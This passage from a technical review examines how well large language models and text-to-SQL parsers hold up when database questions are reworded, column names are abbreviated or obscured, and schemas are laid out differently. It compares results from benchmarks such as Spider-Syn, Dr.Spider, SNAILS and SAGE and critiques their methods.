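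The examples didn't make GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 less sensitive to missing column names. The table compares execution accuracy on Spider and Spider-Realistic.

| Model | Examples | Spider | Spider-Realistic | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | none | 72.3 | 66.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4 | nine | 83.4 | 76.0 | 7.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | none | 74.4 | 67.3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | nine | 77.9 | 67.9 | 10.0 |

Spider-Realistic's harder selection of questions explains part of each gap, but not why the gap grew. The examples could teach a model how to structure a query, but they offered less practice with indirect wording because they came from Spider's training set, where questions often name their columns.

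Retrieval also did little to help models already trained on the task. After Gao and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on Spider, adding examples to its prompt lowered its accuracy from 66.7 percent to between 61 and 62 percent. They suspect that training had fitted the model too closely to prompts without examples.

### Solid-SQL: telling the model where to look

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Solid-SQL*, combined retrieval with a separate model for schema linking. (They are not the team that found links by hiding one word of a question at a time.) Their system works in four stages:

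1. A language model with 8 billion parameters picks out the tables and columns that the question needs. The researchers trained it on about 22,000 examples, including questions that another model had reworded, for instance by changing "singer" to "musician".
2. A larger language model receives the question and the chosen columns, and removes the words that refer to the database. Unlike string matching, this can catch "base" if the first stage has linked it to `home_port`.
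3. The system retrieves seven examples with similar remaining wording. It gives them to the larger model with the full schema and an instruction to "focus on" the chosen columns. The model then writes a query.
4. The system retrieves examples whose queries have a similar structure to that one, and the model writes the final query.

The full schema stays in the prompt so that the model can still find a column that the first stage missed. CHESS lacked this protection because it removed the columns it classified as irrelevant.

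The researchers compared Solid-SQL with DAIL-SQL and with MAC-SQL, which divides the work among several prompts. The figures are execution accuracy in percent.

| Language model | System | Spider | Spider-Syn | Spider-Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | DAIL-SQL | 77.4 | 66.1 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | MAC-SQL | 78.1 | 68.7 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Solid-SQL | 79.9 | 74.6 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | DAIL-SQL | 60.5 | 58.0 | 59.8 |
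| Llama 3 70B | MAC-SQL | 76.3 | 65.1 | 71.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | Solid-SQL | 82.1 | 74.6 | 77.1 |

When words were replaced with synonyms, DAIL-SQL's score with GPT-4o-mini fell 11.3 points, while Solid-SQL's fell only 5.3. With Llama 3, Solid-SQL scored 70.3 percent on the Dr.Spider questions that replace column names with synonyms, compared with 53.3 percent for MAC-SQL. Its lead was smaller when the columns themselves were renamed.

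Retrieval doesn't seem to be the main reason. With Llama 3, Solid-SQL scored 74.0 percent on Spider-Syn with one retrieved example and 73.9 with nine. The instruction to focus on certain columns mattered much more. With three examples in the prompt, it had these effects:

| Prompt | Spider | Spider-Syn | Spider-Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 78.5 | 66.9 | 74.2 |
| With the instruction | 81.7 | 73.8 | 76.0 |

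The gain was largest on synonyms, at 6.9 points. This agrees with the 2020 study in which a parser gained 15 points when given human-corrected links. It also resembles the result for GRED, where information about the current columns helped with new names, but examples of past queries did not.

With no training for the task, the first-stage model chose columns on Spider-Syn with 59.9 percent accuracy. Training on ordinary questions raised this to 82.4 percent, and adding reworded questions raised it only slightly further, to 84.2 percent.

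Liu and colleagues did not test the system without hiding schema words, and Gao and colleagues compared their ways of choosing examples only on the original Spider benchmark. So it is unclear whether hiding those words helps with reworded questions in particular.

### Newer chart benchmarks

Two chart benchmarks from 2026 address some of the weaknesses of nvBench-Rob. *RSIV-Harness* (2026) introduced ODAC-Vis, which covers all 206 of Spider's databases and keeps the subjects used for training out of the test, so a model can't succeed by memorising the test schemas. The model must also work out which database to use, since the request doesn't specify one.

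*VisInteract* (2026) tests systems on 1,098 requests, over 11 databases, that no system could answer reliably without more information. A request for the revenue of the "top-5 products", for example, might mean the five with the most revenue or the five that sold the most units. A language model made each request ambiguous, incomplete or wrong, in some cases by mentioning a column that doesn't exist. The system being tested can question a simulated user, which is another language model that is given the user's intent but doesn't reveal it unless asked.

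Each request has a list of features that a good chart must have, and language models score both the code and the finished chart against that list instead of requiring an exact match. The system proposed in *VisInteract* tries several approaches and shares the user's answers among them. It succeeded more than five times as often as systems that could not ask questions. Much of that advantage came from the test's design, because the other systems had no way to learn what was missing.

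Unlike PRECISE, GRED never prompts the user to choose between two readings. If a renamed column could correspond to either of two new columns, GRED has to pick one, and the user sees a finished chart whether or not the choice is correct.

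## Large language models and reworded database questions, 2022 to 2026

Large language models are trained on so much text that it includes most of the synonyms a parser trained on Spider would miss. They can also write SQL without being trained on questions that repeat column names. If that training alone caused parsers to fail on reworded questions, a model without it should handle them much better than a parser like Picard.

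### Codex without training on Spider

Chang and colleagues made this comparison by running Dr.Spider on Codex, a version of GPT-3 further trained on code from GitHub. They gave Codex the table definitions and three rows from each table, and it scored 74.0 percent on Spider's development set, close to Picard's 79.3. The table shows execution accuracy before and after each change, and relative robustness accuracy, all in percent.

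| What changes | Picard | Codex | Picard, relative robustness | Codex, relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, average of nine kinds | 76.0 → 65.0 | 75.3 → 60.8 | 82.0 | 77.3 |
| Column in the question, by synonym | 71.0 → 57.2 | 68.4 → 54.7 | 77.7 | 76.4 |
| Column implied by phrasing | 86.9 → 64.9 | 80.8 → 51.1 | 73.0 | 60.9 |
| Column implied by an attribute | 58.8 → 56.3 | 68.9 → 46.2 | 82.9 | 64.6 |
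| Value, by synonym | 72.5 → 53.0 | 72.1 → 59.9 | 69.2 | 78.6 |
| Sentence structure only | 79.6 → 78.3 | 76.6 → 69.7 | 96.1 | 87.1 |
| Databases, average of three kinds | 78.9 → 55.0 | 72.6 → 60.7 | 69.0 | 80.0 |
| Columns renamed with synonyms | 73.0 → 56.5 | 68.9 → 62.0 | 74.6 | 84.6 |
| Column names abbreviated | 74.9 → 64.7 | 70.2 → 68.6 | 83.0 | 92.8 |
| Same information in another form | 88.7 → 43.7 | 78.8 → 51.6 | 49.3 | 62.5 |

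Codex performed better than Picard on altered databases but worse on reworded questions. Abbreviated column names lowered its score by less than 2 points, which Chang and colleagues attribute to the many abbreviated schemas on GitHub. But synonyms in the question lowered its score by almost the same amount as Picard's.

Codex did worst when the phrasing only implied a column, as in "which teachers" for "the name of teachers". Chang and colleagues speculate that this is because Codex learned from programmers' code comments, which are less conversational. Another possible reason is that Codex, unlike Picard, had not learned from Spider's training questions that such requests usually call for names. Some of its 30-point loss may therefore come from requirements the questions left unstated, rather than from misunderstanding the questions.

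Codex lost 7 points and Picard lost 1 when paraphrases changed only the sentence structure. Those paraphrases kept the words for columns and values, so word matching does not explain Codex's loss.

### Later models on the older tests

Systems built on later models still scored lower on Spider-Syn than on Spider. GPT-4o-mini scored 5 to 11 points lower, depending on the prompting system, and OmniSQL scored 11.5 points lower. The drop was 7 points for RESDSQL, a smaller parser that picks out the relevant tables and columns before writing the query, a step called schema linking. Handling schema linking separately seems to matter more here than a model's size and general training.

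Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SQLStructEval*, tested newer models on samples of 100 questions. On Spider-Syn, GPT-5-mini scored 22.9 percent, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 33.2 and DeepSeek-V3.1 35.5. On Dr.Spider, they scored 12.2, 24.4 and 26.6 percent respectively. All three scored between 74 and 77 percent on the full Spider development set.

Synonyms are unlikely to have caused these low scores. The much older GPT-4o-mini scored at least 66 percent on Spider-Syn, and the three newer models also scored only 15 to 25 percent on 100 BIRD questions that nobody had reworded. In *SQLSpace*, by Srikanth, Bursztyn and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o scored 43.7 percent on BIRD's development set. Something in the samples or the set-up probably lowered all the scores. Zhou and colleagues also give no scores for the reworded questions in their original form, so readers cannot tell how much the rewording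 lowered accuracy.

Researchers still use Spider-Syn and Spider-Realistic to test new methods, as in *SemanticAgent* (2026) and *SQLoom* (2026). Both papers train models specifically for text-to-SQL, so their results are less informative about what general pretraining achieves by itself.

### Questions written from the gold query

Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL*, tried to test the effect of rewording questions without making schema linking harder. For each of 1,000 examples from Spider's development set, they gave a language model the schema and the gold query, but not the original question. The model wrote ten questions that the query would answer. The same model then turned each question back into SQL.

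They expected questions written this way to stay closer to the schema than Spider's own questions do. Any loss of accuracy would then come from other changes in wording. The table gives execution accuracy in percent.

| Model | Original questions | New questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.5 | 69.2 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1 | 66.9 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.4 | 65.2 | 12.2 |
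| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9 | 42.5 | 20.4 |

The smallest Llama model lost twice as much accuracy as the larger ones, but each model answered questions it had written itself. A weak model may write worse questions as well as worse SQL. Giving every model the same questions would have separated the two effects.

It is also unclear how closely the new questions followed the schema. The prompt specified questions that varied in "phrasing, structure, and wording" but remained logically equivalent. It did not tell the model to keep the column names or to mention every column that the query returns. In the published examples, some changes bring the wording closer to the schema and others move it further away. One Spider question asks about "stations" with a certain capacity, and the new versions correct this to "stadiums". But one of them also replaces "capacity" with "can accommodate", the kind of change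 that Deng and colleagues made for Spider-Realistic.

As evidence that schema linking became easier, Safarzadeh and colleagues divided the rate at which incorrect queries used the wrong tables or columns by the rate for correct queries. The ratio was 13.7 for the original questions and 9.9 for the new ones, which suggests that these errors played a smaller part in the failures on the new questions. But there were also more failures, so the ratio does not show that the errors became rarer overall.

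If the new questions stayed close to the schema, a 10-point drop would be evidence against word matching as the main problem, because the models would be failing even though the important words were still there. That conclusion also requires checking that the new questions still ask for the same thing.

### When a paraphrase loses part of the request

Safarzadeh and colleagues give an example of a question reworded with different grammar but, in their view, the same meaning. The original is a request for the number of countries on each continent, with columns for the continent's ID, its name and the count. The reworded version is "What is the distribution of countries across different continents?"

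The gold query returns all three columns, but the new question doesn't list any. A good analyst would probably answer it with the name of each continent and a count. A model that gave this answer would be scored wrong on execution accuracy because the answer lacks the continent's ID, which the new question doesn't mention. The model would seem unable to handle rewording, even though it had answered the question it was given.

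Another original question asks for the maker of the car produced in the earliest year and for the year itself. The paper prints five new versions, and all of them ask for the makers but not the year, so a system that answered any of them literally would leave out the year column.

Safarzadeh and colleagues checked the paraphrases mainly with Sentence-BERT, an embedding model that scores how similar two sentences are. They considered a paraphrase faithful if it scored above 0.6, and over 98 percent of the questions passed. The average score on Spider was 0.81. The question about car makers scored 0.53, so it would fail. But the score measures general similarity, so a paraphrase that drops one of several requested columns can still score high.

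They also propose a way to allow for faulty paraphrases:

A_true = A_para ± (1 − CS) × A_para

Here A_para is the accuracy on the new questions and CS is a confidence score between 0 and 1 for how well they preserve the meaning. The result depends heavily on which score is used. If CS is the average similarity, 0.81, the corrected accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B could lie anywhere from 54.2 to 79.6 percent, a range that includes its original 77.1. If CS is the share of questions that passed the threshold, 98 percent, the range is only 65.6 to 68.2 percent, which is a clear drop. The formula needs the share of questions that still call for exactly the gold query's result, and neither score measures that.

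The losses were concentrated in certain kinds of query. The figures below are for Llama 3.3 70B on Spider.

| Gold query | Questions | Original | New | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts its results | 222 | 74.8 | 46.8 | 27.9 |
| Does not sort | 774 | 77.8 | 72.5 | 5.2 |
| Groups rows | 265 | 62.3 | 47.6 | 14.6 |
| Does not group | 731 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 8.7 |

Questions that require sorting make up 22 percent of the set but account for about 60 percent of the total drop. Word matching could be part of the reason, since sorting scores also fell sharply on Spider-Realistic, where the questions don't mention column names. The drop could also come from faulty questions, since a question written from a sorting query can easily omit the order or ask for "the makers" when the query returns only one.

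The same model lost only about 2 points on BIRD, and it did slightly better on the new versions of BIRD's sorted queries. A generally fragile model should have lost more. If the researchers used BIRD's standard scoring, which ignores the order of rows, failing to sort them would not have lowered the score. BIRD's original questions are also less explicit than Spider's, so a question written from the gold query may add as much useful detail as it removes.

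In a further test, wording affected individual answers. GPT-4o mini tried each original Spider question ten times and got 81.3 percent of them right at least once. When it tried ten different wordings of each question once each, it got at least one right for 84.6 percent of the questions. On a single attempt, it averaged 76.0 percent with the original wording and 67.1 percent with the different wordings. The model could therefore solve most of the problems in at least one wording, but some wordings of a question worked better than others. Either the model's sensitivity to wording or detail lost in the rewording would produce this pattern.

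### Typing errors, translation and agents

The models in Safarzadeh and colleagues' study were already old by 2026. In March of that year, Tu and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 and the older GPT-4.1 in two settings. In the single-pass setting, a model wrote one query for each of 200 Spider questions without running it. In the agent setting, a model could explore the database, run queries, read the errors and try again. The agents answered 135 harder questions from Spider 2.0-Lite, a version of Spider 2.0 limited to text-to-SQL.

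The researchers altered the questions in nine main ways. Four added surface noise: wrong keys, swapped letters, random capitals and misplaced spaces. The other five changed the language. The examples below come from a question about the year in which traffic accidents had unusual main causes:

| Change | Original words | Altered words |
|---|---|---|
| Translated into Chinese and back | "different from those in other years" | "different from other years" |
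| Translated into Chinese | The whole question in English | The whole question in Chinese |
| Past tense | "were the two most common causes" | "was the two most common causes" |
| Future tense | "were the two most common causes" | "will be the two most common causes" |
| Altered word endings | "were the two most common causes" | "been the two most commoner causes" |

The models generally held up well against several of these changes. Tu and colleagues conclude that surface noise harms single-pass systems more than agents, while changes to the language harm agents more. The agents were fairly stable when capitals or spaces changed, but their performance fell more when the question was in Chinese, had been translated into Chinese and back, or had altered word endings.

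In the single-pass setting, wrong keys and both kinds of translation all caused some of the largest drops, which makes this contrast less clear. The two settings also used different questions, as Tu and colleagues acknowledge. Spider is too easy to test agents well, and Spider 2.0 is too hard for most single-pass systems (GPT-4.1 scored only 12 to 15 percent on it even as an agent). The difference between the settings could therefore come from the questions rather than from how the models worked.

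The samples are also small. With 135 questions, each one is worth 0.7 points, so a 4-point drop means only five or six fewer correct answers. The models sometimes gave different answers to the same input even on settings meant to prevent this, so the researchers averaged five runs. This reduces variation between runs but does not make the 135 questions more representative.

They also tested the agents after altering just one sentence of each request instead of all of them. Accuracy was higher, especially for the changes to the language. This supports the view that those changes caused the losses, though the test still doesn't compare agents with single-pass systems.

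Few of these changes resemble the ones that earlier studies used to test word matching, and none replaced a column's name with a synonym. Most of the language changes produced bad grammar, and the questions in the future tense were about accidents that the database can't contain yet. Translation into Chinese is the closest to the earlier tests, because it removes nearly every word that the question shares with an English schema. A system that relied on matching strings would fail almost completely on the translated questions, but Tu and colleagues describe larger drops, not near-total failure. Some of those drops may have come from translating values stored in the database. If a translator writes "Oban" in Chinese characters, the model has to recover the English spelling before it can find the port.

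### A different query is not always a wrong one

Zhou and colleagues studied whether rewording a question changes how a model builds its query. They had a language model paraphrase 200 Spider questions, then checked the paraphrases by hand and discarded any that changed the requested columns, the filters, the order or the number of results. This check should have removed paraphrases like the one about the "distribution of countries".

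Each tested model then wrote ten queries for every wording. The researchers removed trivial differences, such as spacing and the order of conditions joined by AND, and found the most common query structure for each wording. They counted a question as sensitive if the most common structure for any paraphrase differed from that for the original. They repeated the test with the tables or columns listed in a different order.

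| Model | Sensitive to rewording, out of 200 | Sensitive to schema order, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 180 | 128 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 154 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 103 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79 | 29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39 | 13 |

GPT-5-mini changed its usual structure for nearly five times as many questions as Gemini 3 Pro did. But these are counts of changed structures, not of errors, and many changes are harmless. Asked to "show all countries and the number of singers in each country", one model wrote the first of these queries. For "How many singers are from each country?" it wrote the second:

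```
SELECT Country, COUNT(Singer_ID) FROM singer GROUP BY Country
SELECT Country, COUNT(*) FROM singer GROUP BY Country
```

The first counts the singers who have an ID and the second counts all rows. If every singer has an ID, the results are the same. Other changes are riskier. To find the car with the lowest horsepower, a query can sort the cars by horsepower and take the first, or it can find the minimum and return every car that matches it. These queries give different results if two or more cars tie for the lowest horsepower.

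Chance also affects the counts, because the models' queries varied even when the wording stayed the same. On Spider as a whole, GPT-5-mini's most common structure made up only 65 percent of its queries on average. If a model writes structure A 60 percent of the time and structure B 40 percent of the time, whatever the wording, and writes ten queries for each of two wordings, the most common structure will differ between the wordings about 39 percent of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. With several paraphrases per question, at least one difference is even more likely. Testing the original wording several times would have shown how much of GPT-5-mini's total was due to chance.

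But chance alone would not explain why every model was more sensitive to rewording than to schema order, unless the two tests used different numbers of variants. Inconsistent queries also matter in practice, because someone who checks a query before trusting it has to check again if a small change in wording produces a different query.

### Automated searches for failures

Most of these studies choose the changes in advance. Wang, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Rules*, had a program look for changes that make a model fail. (This is a different team from RAT-SQL's.) Their system, SAGE, starts from questions that the model has answered correctly and works as follows:

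1. A language model proposes three ways in which the tested model might misunderstand each question.
2. It alters the question, or the descriptions and sample values of some columns, to bring about that misunderstanding. The column names stay the same.
3. A checker, which is also a language model, rejects changes that would alter the correct answer.
4. If the tested model now gets the answer wrong, SAGE summarises the failure and uses the summary to guide later attempts.

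SAGE ran for up to three rounds on questions that three open models had originally answered correctly. It found a failure for an average of 58 percent of the Spider questions and 77 percent of the BIRD questions. GPT-4o failed on 65.8 percent after one round that reused tactics from another model.

These worst-case figures give the chance that at least one change defeats the model, rather than the chance that an ordinary user's wording would. The rules allow up to 21 attempts per question. If a model had a 5 percent chance of failing each attempt independently, it would fail at least once over 21 attempts on about 66 percent of the questions.

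The first round is a better measure of how fragile the models were. With at most three attempts per BIRD question, SAGE found failures for 54 percent of the questions that Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model, had answered correctly, or roughly a 23 percent chance of failure per attempt. After three rounds, the total was 84 percent. When SAGE changed only the questions and BIRD's accompanying hints, the total was still 74 percent.

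Flaws in the altered questions may have caused some of the failures. The prompt tells SAGE to preserve the answer but also to introduce "more contextual framing, ambiguity, or reasoning cues", and an ambiguous question may have more than one right answer. Three graduate students judged 100 of the altered examples, and the checker's verdicts matched their majority view 89.3 percent of the time. A search for failures also tends to pick out changes that the checker wrongly approved, because a change that alters the correct answer is very likely to be counted as a failure.

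Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 1,580 of the altered examples. Its accuracy rose from 4.4 to 9.6 percent under SAGE's attack and from 42.6 to 52.9 percent on ordinary BIRD questions. They did not compare this with training on the same number of unaltered BIRD questions, so the larger gain may come from training on BIRD questions in general rather than from the alterations.

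Srikanth and colleagues looked for weaknesses without altering any questions. They described each question and its query with 187 yes-or-no features, such as whether it uses exact column names, and sorted the Spider and BIRD questions into 14 groups with similar features. They then tested 13 models on each group, and all 13 did badly on the same two groups. GPT-4o scored 27 and 33 percent on those two and 88 percent on its best group.

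Questions in the worst group had complicated conditions and technical jargon, and 223 of the 230 came from BIRD. Jargon is partly a vocabulary problem, but the complicated conditions would be hard in any wording. The feature labels are also rough, since the model that assigned them was right only 73 percent of the time in a check by two of the researchers.

They also used a simple classifier to predict which BIRD questions a model would get wrong, then had GPT-4o rewrite those questions to remove features associated with failure. One rewrite raised the accuracy of Code Gemma 7B from 31.2 to 31.9 percent. With three rewrites it reached 37.7 percent, but that figure counts a question as correct if any of the three led to a correct answer. A user would not know which one to trust, and three attempts at the original wording might also have raised accuracy.

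### Did the models memorise Spider?

Spider's development questions and their gold queries have been public since 2018, so they may well be in the training data of recent language models. A model that had memorised a question could answer it but fail when someone reworded it, and that failure would look the same as one caused by word matching.

*SPENCE* (2026) ranks paraphrases by how much their grammar differs from the original question's and measures accuracy at each rank. On Spider, all six models lost accuracy even on the closest paraphrases, and by the eighth to tenth ranks they had lost more than 10 to 15 points. On SParC, a later benchmark of multi-turn questions about Spider's databases, accuracy was stable or slightly better for the first one to three ranks, then fell. The paper interprets the early drop on Spider as a sign that models have seen that benchmark's questions.

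Memorisation could explain the small loss on BIRD in Safarzadeh and colleagues' study, since BIRD is five years newer than Spider. It could also explain Codex's 7-point loss on paraphrases that changed only the sentence structure. But both results could occur without memorisation, because paraphrases with very different grammar are more likely to have lost part of the request, and Spider's unusually explicit questions have more detail to lose than BIRD's.

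Other evidence suggests that models are not simply reproducing memorised gold queries. A memorised query would contain the original column names, so it should fail when they change. Codex lost less than 2 points when the names were abbreviated and 7 when they were replaced with synonyms, in both cases less than Picard. Newer models also score far below what perfect recall would give, with GPT-5-mini at 74.1 percent on Spider's development set and Gemini 3 Pro at 84.2. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini's queries had the same structure as the gold query only 20 percent of the time, and no model exceeded 40 percent.

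If a question appeared often enough in its training data, a model may still have learned which tables the question needs or which columns the benchmark requires, without memorizing the query itself. That would give the original wording an advantage over a paraphrase.

Dave and colleagues describe a move towards live benchmarks such as LiveSQLBench, which are meant to exclude questions that models have already seen. If researchers wrote new questions about unpublished databases, made them as explicit as Spider's, then reworded them and checked every paraphrase, memorisation could not explain a drop in accuracy.

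## Large language models and the names and layout of databases, 2024 to 2026

Matching depends on the names in the database as well as the wording of the question, and those names are often far worse than Spider's. In *SNAILS*, Luoma and Kumar (2025) measured how much bad names reduce a large language model's performance. They wrote 503 new questions about nine real databases that no text-to-SQL benchmark had used, so the models could not have memorised the gold queries. Six of the databases hold plant and animal records from the US National Park Service. The others cover car crashes, New York schools and a demonstration company in SAP's business software.

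### Plain names and cryptic names

Luoma and Kumar sorted names into three grades. The invoice names below come from a summary by ADALab, their research group.

| Grade | What a non-expert can tell from the name | Column for plant height | Table of past invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | The meaning, from full words or common acronyms | `vegetation_height` | `invoice_history` |
| Low | Usually the meaning, despite abbreviations | `VegHeight` | `inv_hist` |
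| Least | Nothing reliable without documentation | `VgHt` | `ADOC` |

In a technical report on the project, Luoma and Kumar also give each database an overall score:

score = share of Regular names + 0.5 × share of Low names

The park databases score between 0.70 and 0.84, the schools database 0.68, the crash database 0.59 and SAP's 0.49. Cryptic names are common elsewhere too. Luoma and Kumar trained a classifier to grade names and ran it on SchemaPile, a collection of more than 22,000 real schemas. In 32 percent of those schemas, 10 percent or more of the names were graded Least. Names in Spider and BIRD are plainer than those in SchemaPile, so scores on those benchmarks probably make the problem look smaller than it is.

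To isolate the effect of names, the researchers gave each database three further sets of names, one for each grade, and kept the questions, data and table structure the same. GPT-3.5 wrote the abbreviations and people checked them. In the most cryptic version, a table of species found in a park was called `TSW`, and its columns were `Sp`, `S_Yr` and `Pk`. The model being tested wrote its query with the new names, and a program restored the original names before running it.

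The scoring was more careful than usual. It allowed extra columns, and the researchers then read every query that had returned the right result. They rejected about 2 percent of these, including one that used SAP's table `AHEM` instead of `OHEM`, the table of employees, and returned the right rows by luck.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Phind-CodeLlama, an open model with 34 billion parameters. To measure column selection, they calculated the share of the gold query's tables and columns that also appeared in the model's query. Changing Regular or Low names to Least names reduced this share by about 20 percent for every model. Changing Regular names to Low made much less difference, especially for Gemini and GPT-4o. DIN-SQL and CodeS, which divide the work into several steps, were also sensitive to bad names.

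Plain names correlated only weakly with correct answers. Kendall's tau, a measure of correlation that runs from −1 to 1, was 0.09 for Gemini 1.5 and 0.19 for Phind-CodeLlama and CodeS. Renaming everything in full words raised accuracy on databases that scored below 0.69, with one exception. Above that score, the original names generally did best. The 0.69 threshold is a rough guide at most, because only three databases fell below it and six above.

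Simple word matching does not explain this pattern well. A parser that compared whole words would lose its match if `invoice_history` became `inv_hist`, but the better models handled most abbreviations of that kind. They did much worse when even a human reader could no longer tell what the name meant.

Some of the models' success with cryptic names may come from memory, because the databases are public even though the questions were new. When Luoma and Kumar asked Code-Bison, a Google model that they later dropped from the study, about trees with a "codominant" canopy position, it wrote `CanPos = 2`. The prompt didn't include the code for codominant, so the model's training data probably included something about that database. A model would not have this advantage with a company's private tables.

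### The same facts in ten layouts

A database can have plain names and still be hard to query because of how its tables are arranged. Suppose the ferry company buys a tug, the Brodie. It could give tugs their own table, or it could put all its ships in one:

| name | type | home_port |
|---|---|---|
| Isla | ferry | Oban |
| Corran | ferry | Mallaig |
| Mira | ferry | Oban |
| Brodie | tug | Oban |

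Someone asks, "How many ferries have Oban as their home port?" The first query below is right for separate tables, and the second is right for the combined table:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ferries WHERE home_port = 'Oban'
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ships WHERE home_port = 'Oban' AND type = 'ferry'
```

Both queries return 2. If a model leaves out the condition on `type`, the second query also counts the tug and returns 3. The words "home port" match the right column in either layout, so matching them does not prevent this mistake.

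Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande (2026), in *Same Data, Different Schemas*, tested models on such differences. They began with a *conceptual design* for a social media service, which lists the kinds of things in the data and how they are related without dividing them into tables. From this one design they generated ten schemas by varying three choices:

- Related kinds of things, such as live streams and other live content, can share a table or have separate ones.
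- A list, such as the quality settings of a video, can sit in one column or in its own table.
- A relationship, such as who produced a video, can be a column or its own table.

The researchers filled every schema with the same data and asked the same 15 questions. Because the models varied so much in which columns they returned, the researchers prompted them to return only the columns needed to identify each answer. For each of the 45 pairs of schemas, they counted how many questions produced identical results on both. They repeated the test on a retail database. The table shows the average agreement in percent.

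| Model family | Social media | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81.6 | 88.7 |
| Claude | 67.8 | 82.2 |
| ChatGPT | 43.6 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek | 33.9 | 47.4 |

The retail test used newer models and clearer questions, so the higher figures could reflect either.

These scores measure agreement between a model's answers on different schemas, not accuracy, since the researchers had no gold queries. One wrong answer among ten schemas can cause disagreement in nine of the 45 pairs, so a model can be right nine times out of ten and still have only 80 percent agreement. If each query has the same probability p of being right, errors are independent, and no two wrong answers match, the expected agreement is p². On those assumptions, Gemini's 81.6 percent would mean that about 90 percent of its answers were right, and DeepSeek's 33.9 percent would mean about 58 percent. As in Ma and Wang's tests, a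 mistake that a model repeated on every schema would go unnoticed.

Kanchinadam and colleagues traced several disagreements to the layout of the database. One question was which streamers had hosted the most live streams. In one schema, live streams shared a table with other live content, which has no host. Gemini counted all the rows for each host, so its top "streamer" was an empty value with 2,000 streams. Another question was how often people had viewed each creator's content. In a schema with no separate table for creators, the query used the table of streamers, who are only one kind of creator, and returned 1,480 rows instead of 2,843.

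Other disagreements are weaker evidence about the effect of layout. Asked how many clips came from each live stream, Claude included streams with no clips when it queried one schema and left them out when it queried another. The question allows both readings, though a user would hardly expect the choice to depend on the table layout. DeepSeek answered correctly on one schema and incorrectly on another, although the relevant tables had the same structure, so some of the disagreement is due to chance. The researchers collected only one query per question and schema, so they could not measure how much was chance.

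They conclude that schemas with clearly separated tables are easier for models and that merged tables cause more errors. ChatGPT was an exception, doing relatively well on some of the mixed schemas and badly on one that kept nearly everything separate. Agreement was also higher when a question involved counting over a single relationship than when it combined several.

In a second run on the retail data, the prompt also included the conceptual design and a description of how the schema had been derived from it. Disagreement fell from an average of 28 percent across the four models to about 10 percent, so much of it had come from missing information about what the tables represented. Even with the design, every model had problems with a question about which clothes are paired with the most accessories. The top item had five accessories in one schema and four in another. Kanchinadam and colleagues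 acknowledge that few organisations have such a design available.

They suggest that models rely on surface matches between questions and schemas, and that a new layout disrupts these matches. That could explain the mistake with the streamers table, whose name was close to what the question asked for. It does not explain a missing condition on a type column, or a count that silently drops streams with no clips. In those cases the model chose suitable tables and columns but did not account for which rows they contained. *EvoSchema* found a similar contrast for Code Llama, which lost far more accuracy when tables were split than when columns were renamed.

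### Four ways to change what the model receives

An organisation can leave the model alone and give it better information about the database. Suppose the ferry table had a column called `hm_prt`:

| Repair | What the model would receive |
|---|---|
| Expand the abbreviation | `hm_prt` (home port) |
| Add a description | `hm_prt`: the port where the ship is based, not where it last called |
| Add business terms | "base" and "stationed at" refer to `hm_prt` |
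| Rename the column | `home_port` |

*Columbo* (Cai, Sheen and Doan, 2025) uses GPT-4o to expand abbreviated column names. It first groups related tables and summarises them. It then splits each column name into parts, expands each part and joins the results. Finally, it looks for parts it has expanded in different ways, such as "dt" as both "date" and "data", and decides whether one expansion should apply everywhere.

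Surrounding names can help a model expand an abbreviated column name. GPT-4o might expand `RUSS_CD` to "Russian code", but given the table name `RUSSELL_INDEX`, it can produce "Russell code". The table below gives the percentage of names that Columbo and an earlier system, NameGuess, expanded correctly, allowing for synonyms.

| Source of the names | NameGuess | Columbo | Columbo without table names |
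|---|---|---|---|
| City records, abbreviated by a program | 81.5 | 85.2 | 85.6 |
| Finance | 73.8 | 87.6 | 83.1 |
| University | 63.2 | 92.2 | 83.5 |
| AdventureWorks, from Microsoft | 72.6 | 93.3 | 83.1 |
| Environmental science | 65.3 | 90.7 | 89.4 |

Cai and colleagues did not test whether expanding abbreviated column names improves text-to-SQL accuracy. They cite an earlier finding that abbreviated names reduce it by 10.5 percent, which suggests how much accuracy expansion could recover. Their evidence of practical value comes from an environmental data archive, whose staff wanted to match 36,000 column names to a standard list of concepts. Ordinary matching methods were less than 30 percent accurate on a labelled sample, and expanding the names first raised accuracy to 83 percent. The archive now runs Columbo on new tables, and its staff still check each proposed match.

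A column's description can contain facts that would never fit in its name. The New York schools database has a column called `num_teach_inexp`. Luoma and Kumar's renaming program searched the database's documentation and expanded this to `number_of_teachers_inexperienced`. The documentation defines inexperienced teachers as those with fewer than four years in their positions. The new name leaves out this definition, so a model could easily mistakenly use the column to answer a question about teachers in their first year.

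Measured gains from column descriptions vary widely, from 4 points for RAT-SQL on KaggleDBQA to about 20 for GRED on charts with renamed columns. Somebody has to write the descriptions and revise them whenever a column's meaning changes. The descriptions also lengthen every prompt, which Luoma and Kumar consider a serious drawback for large schemas. SAP's demonstration database has 90,477 columns, so ten words for each would come to about 900,000 words.

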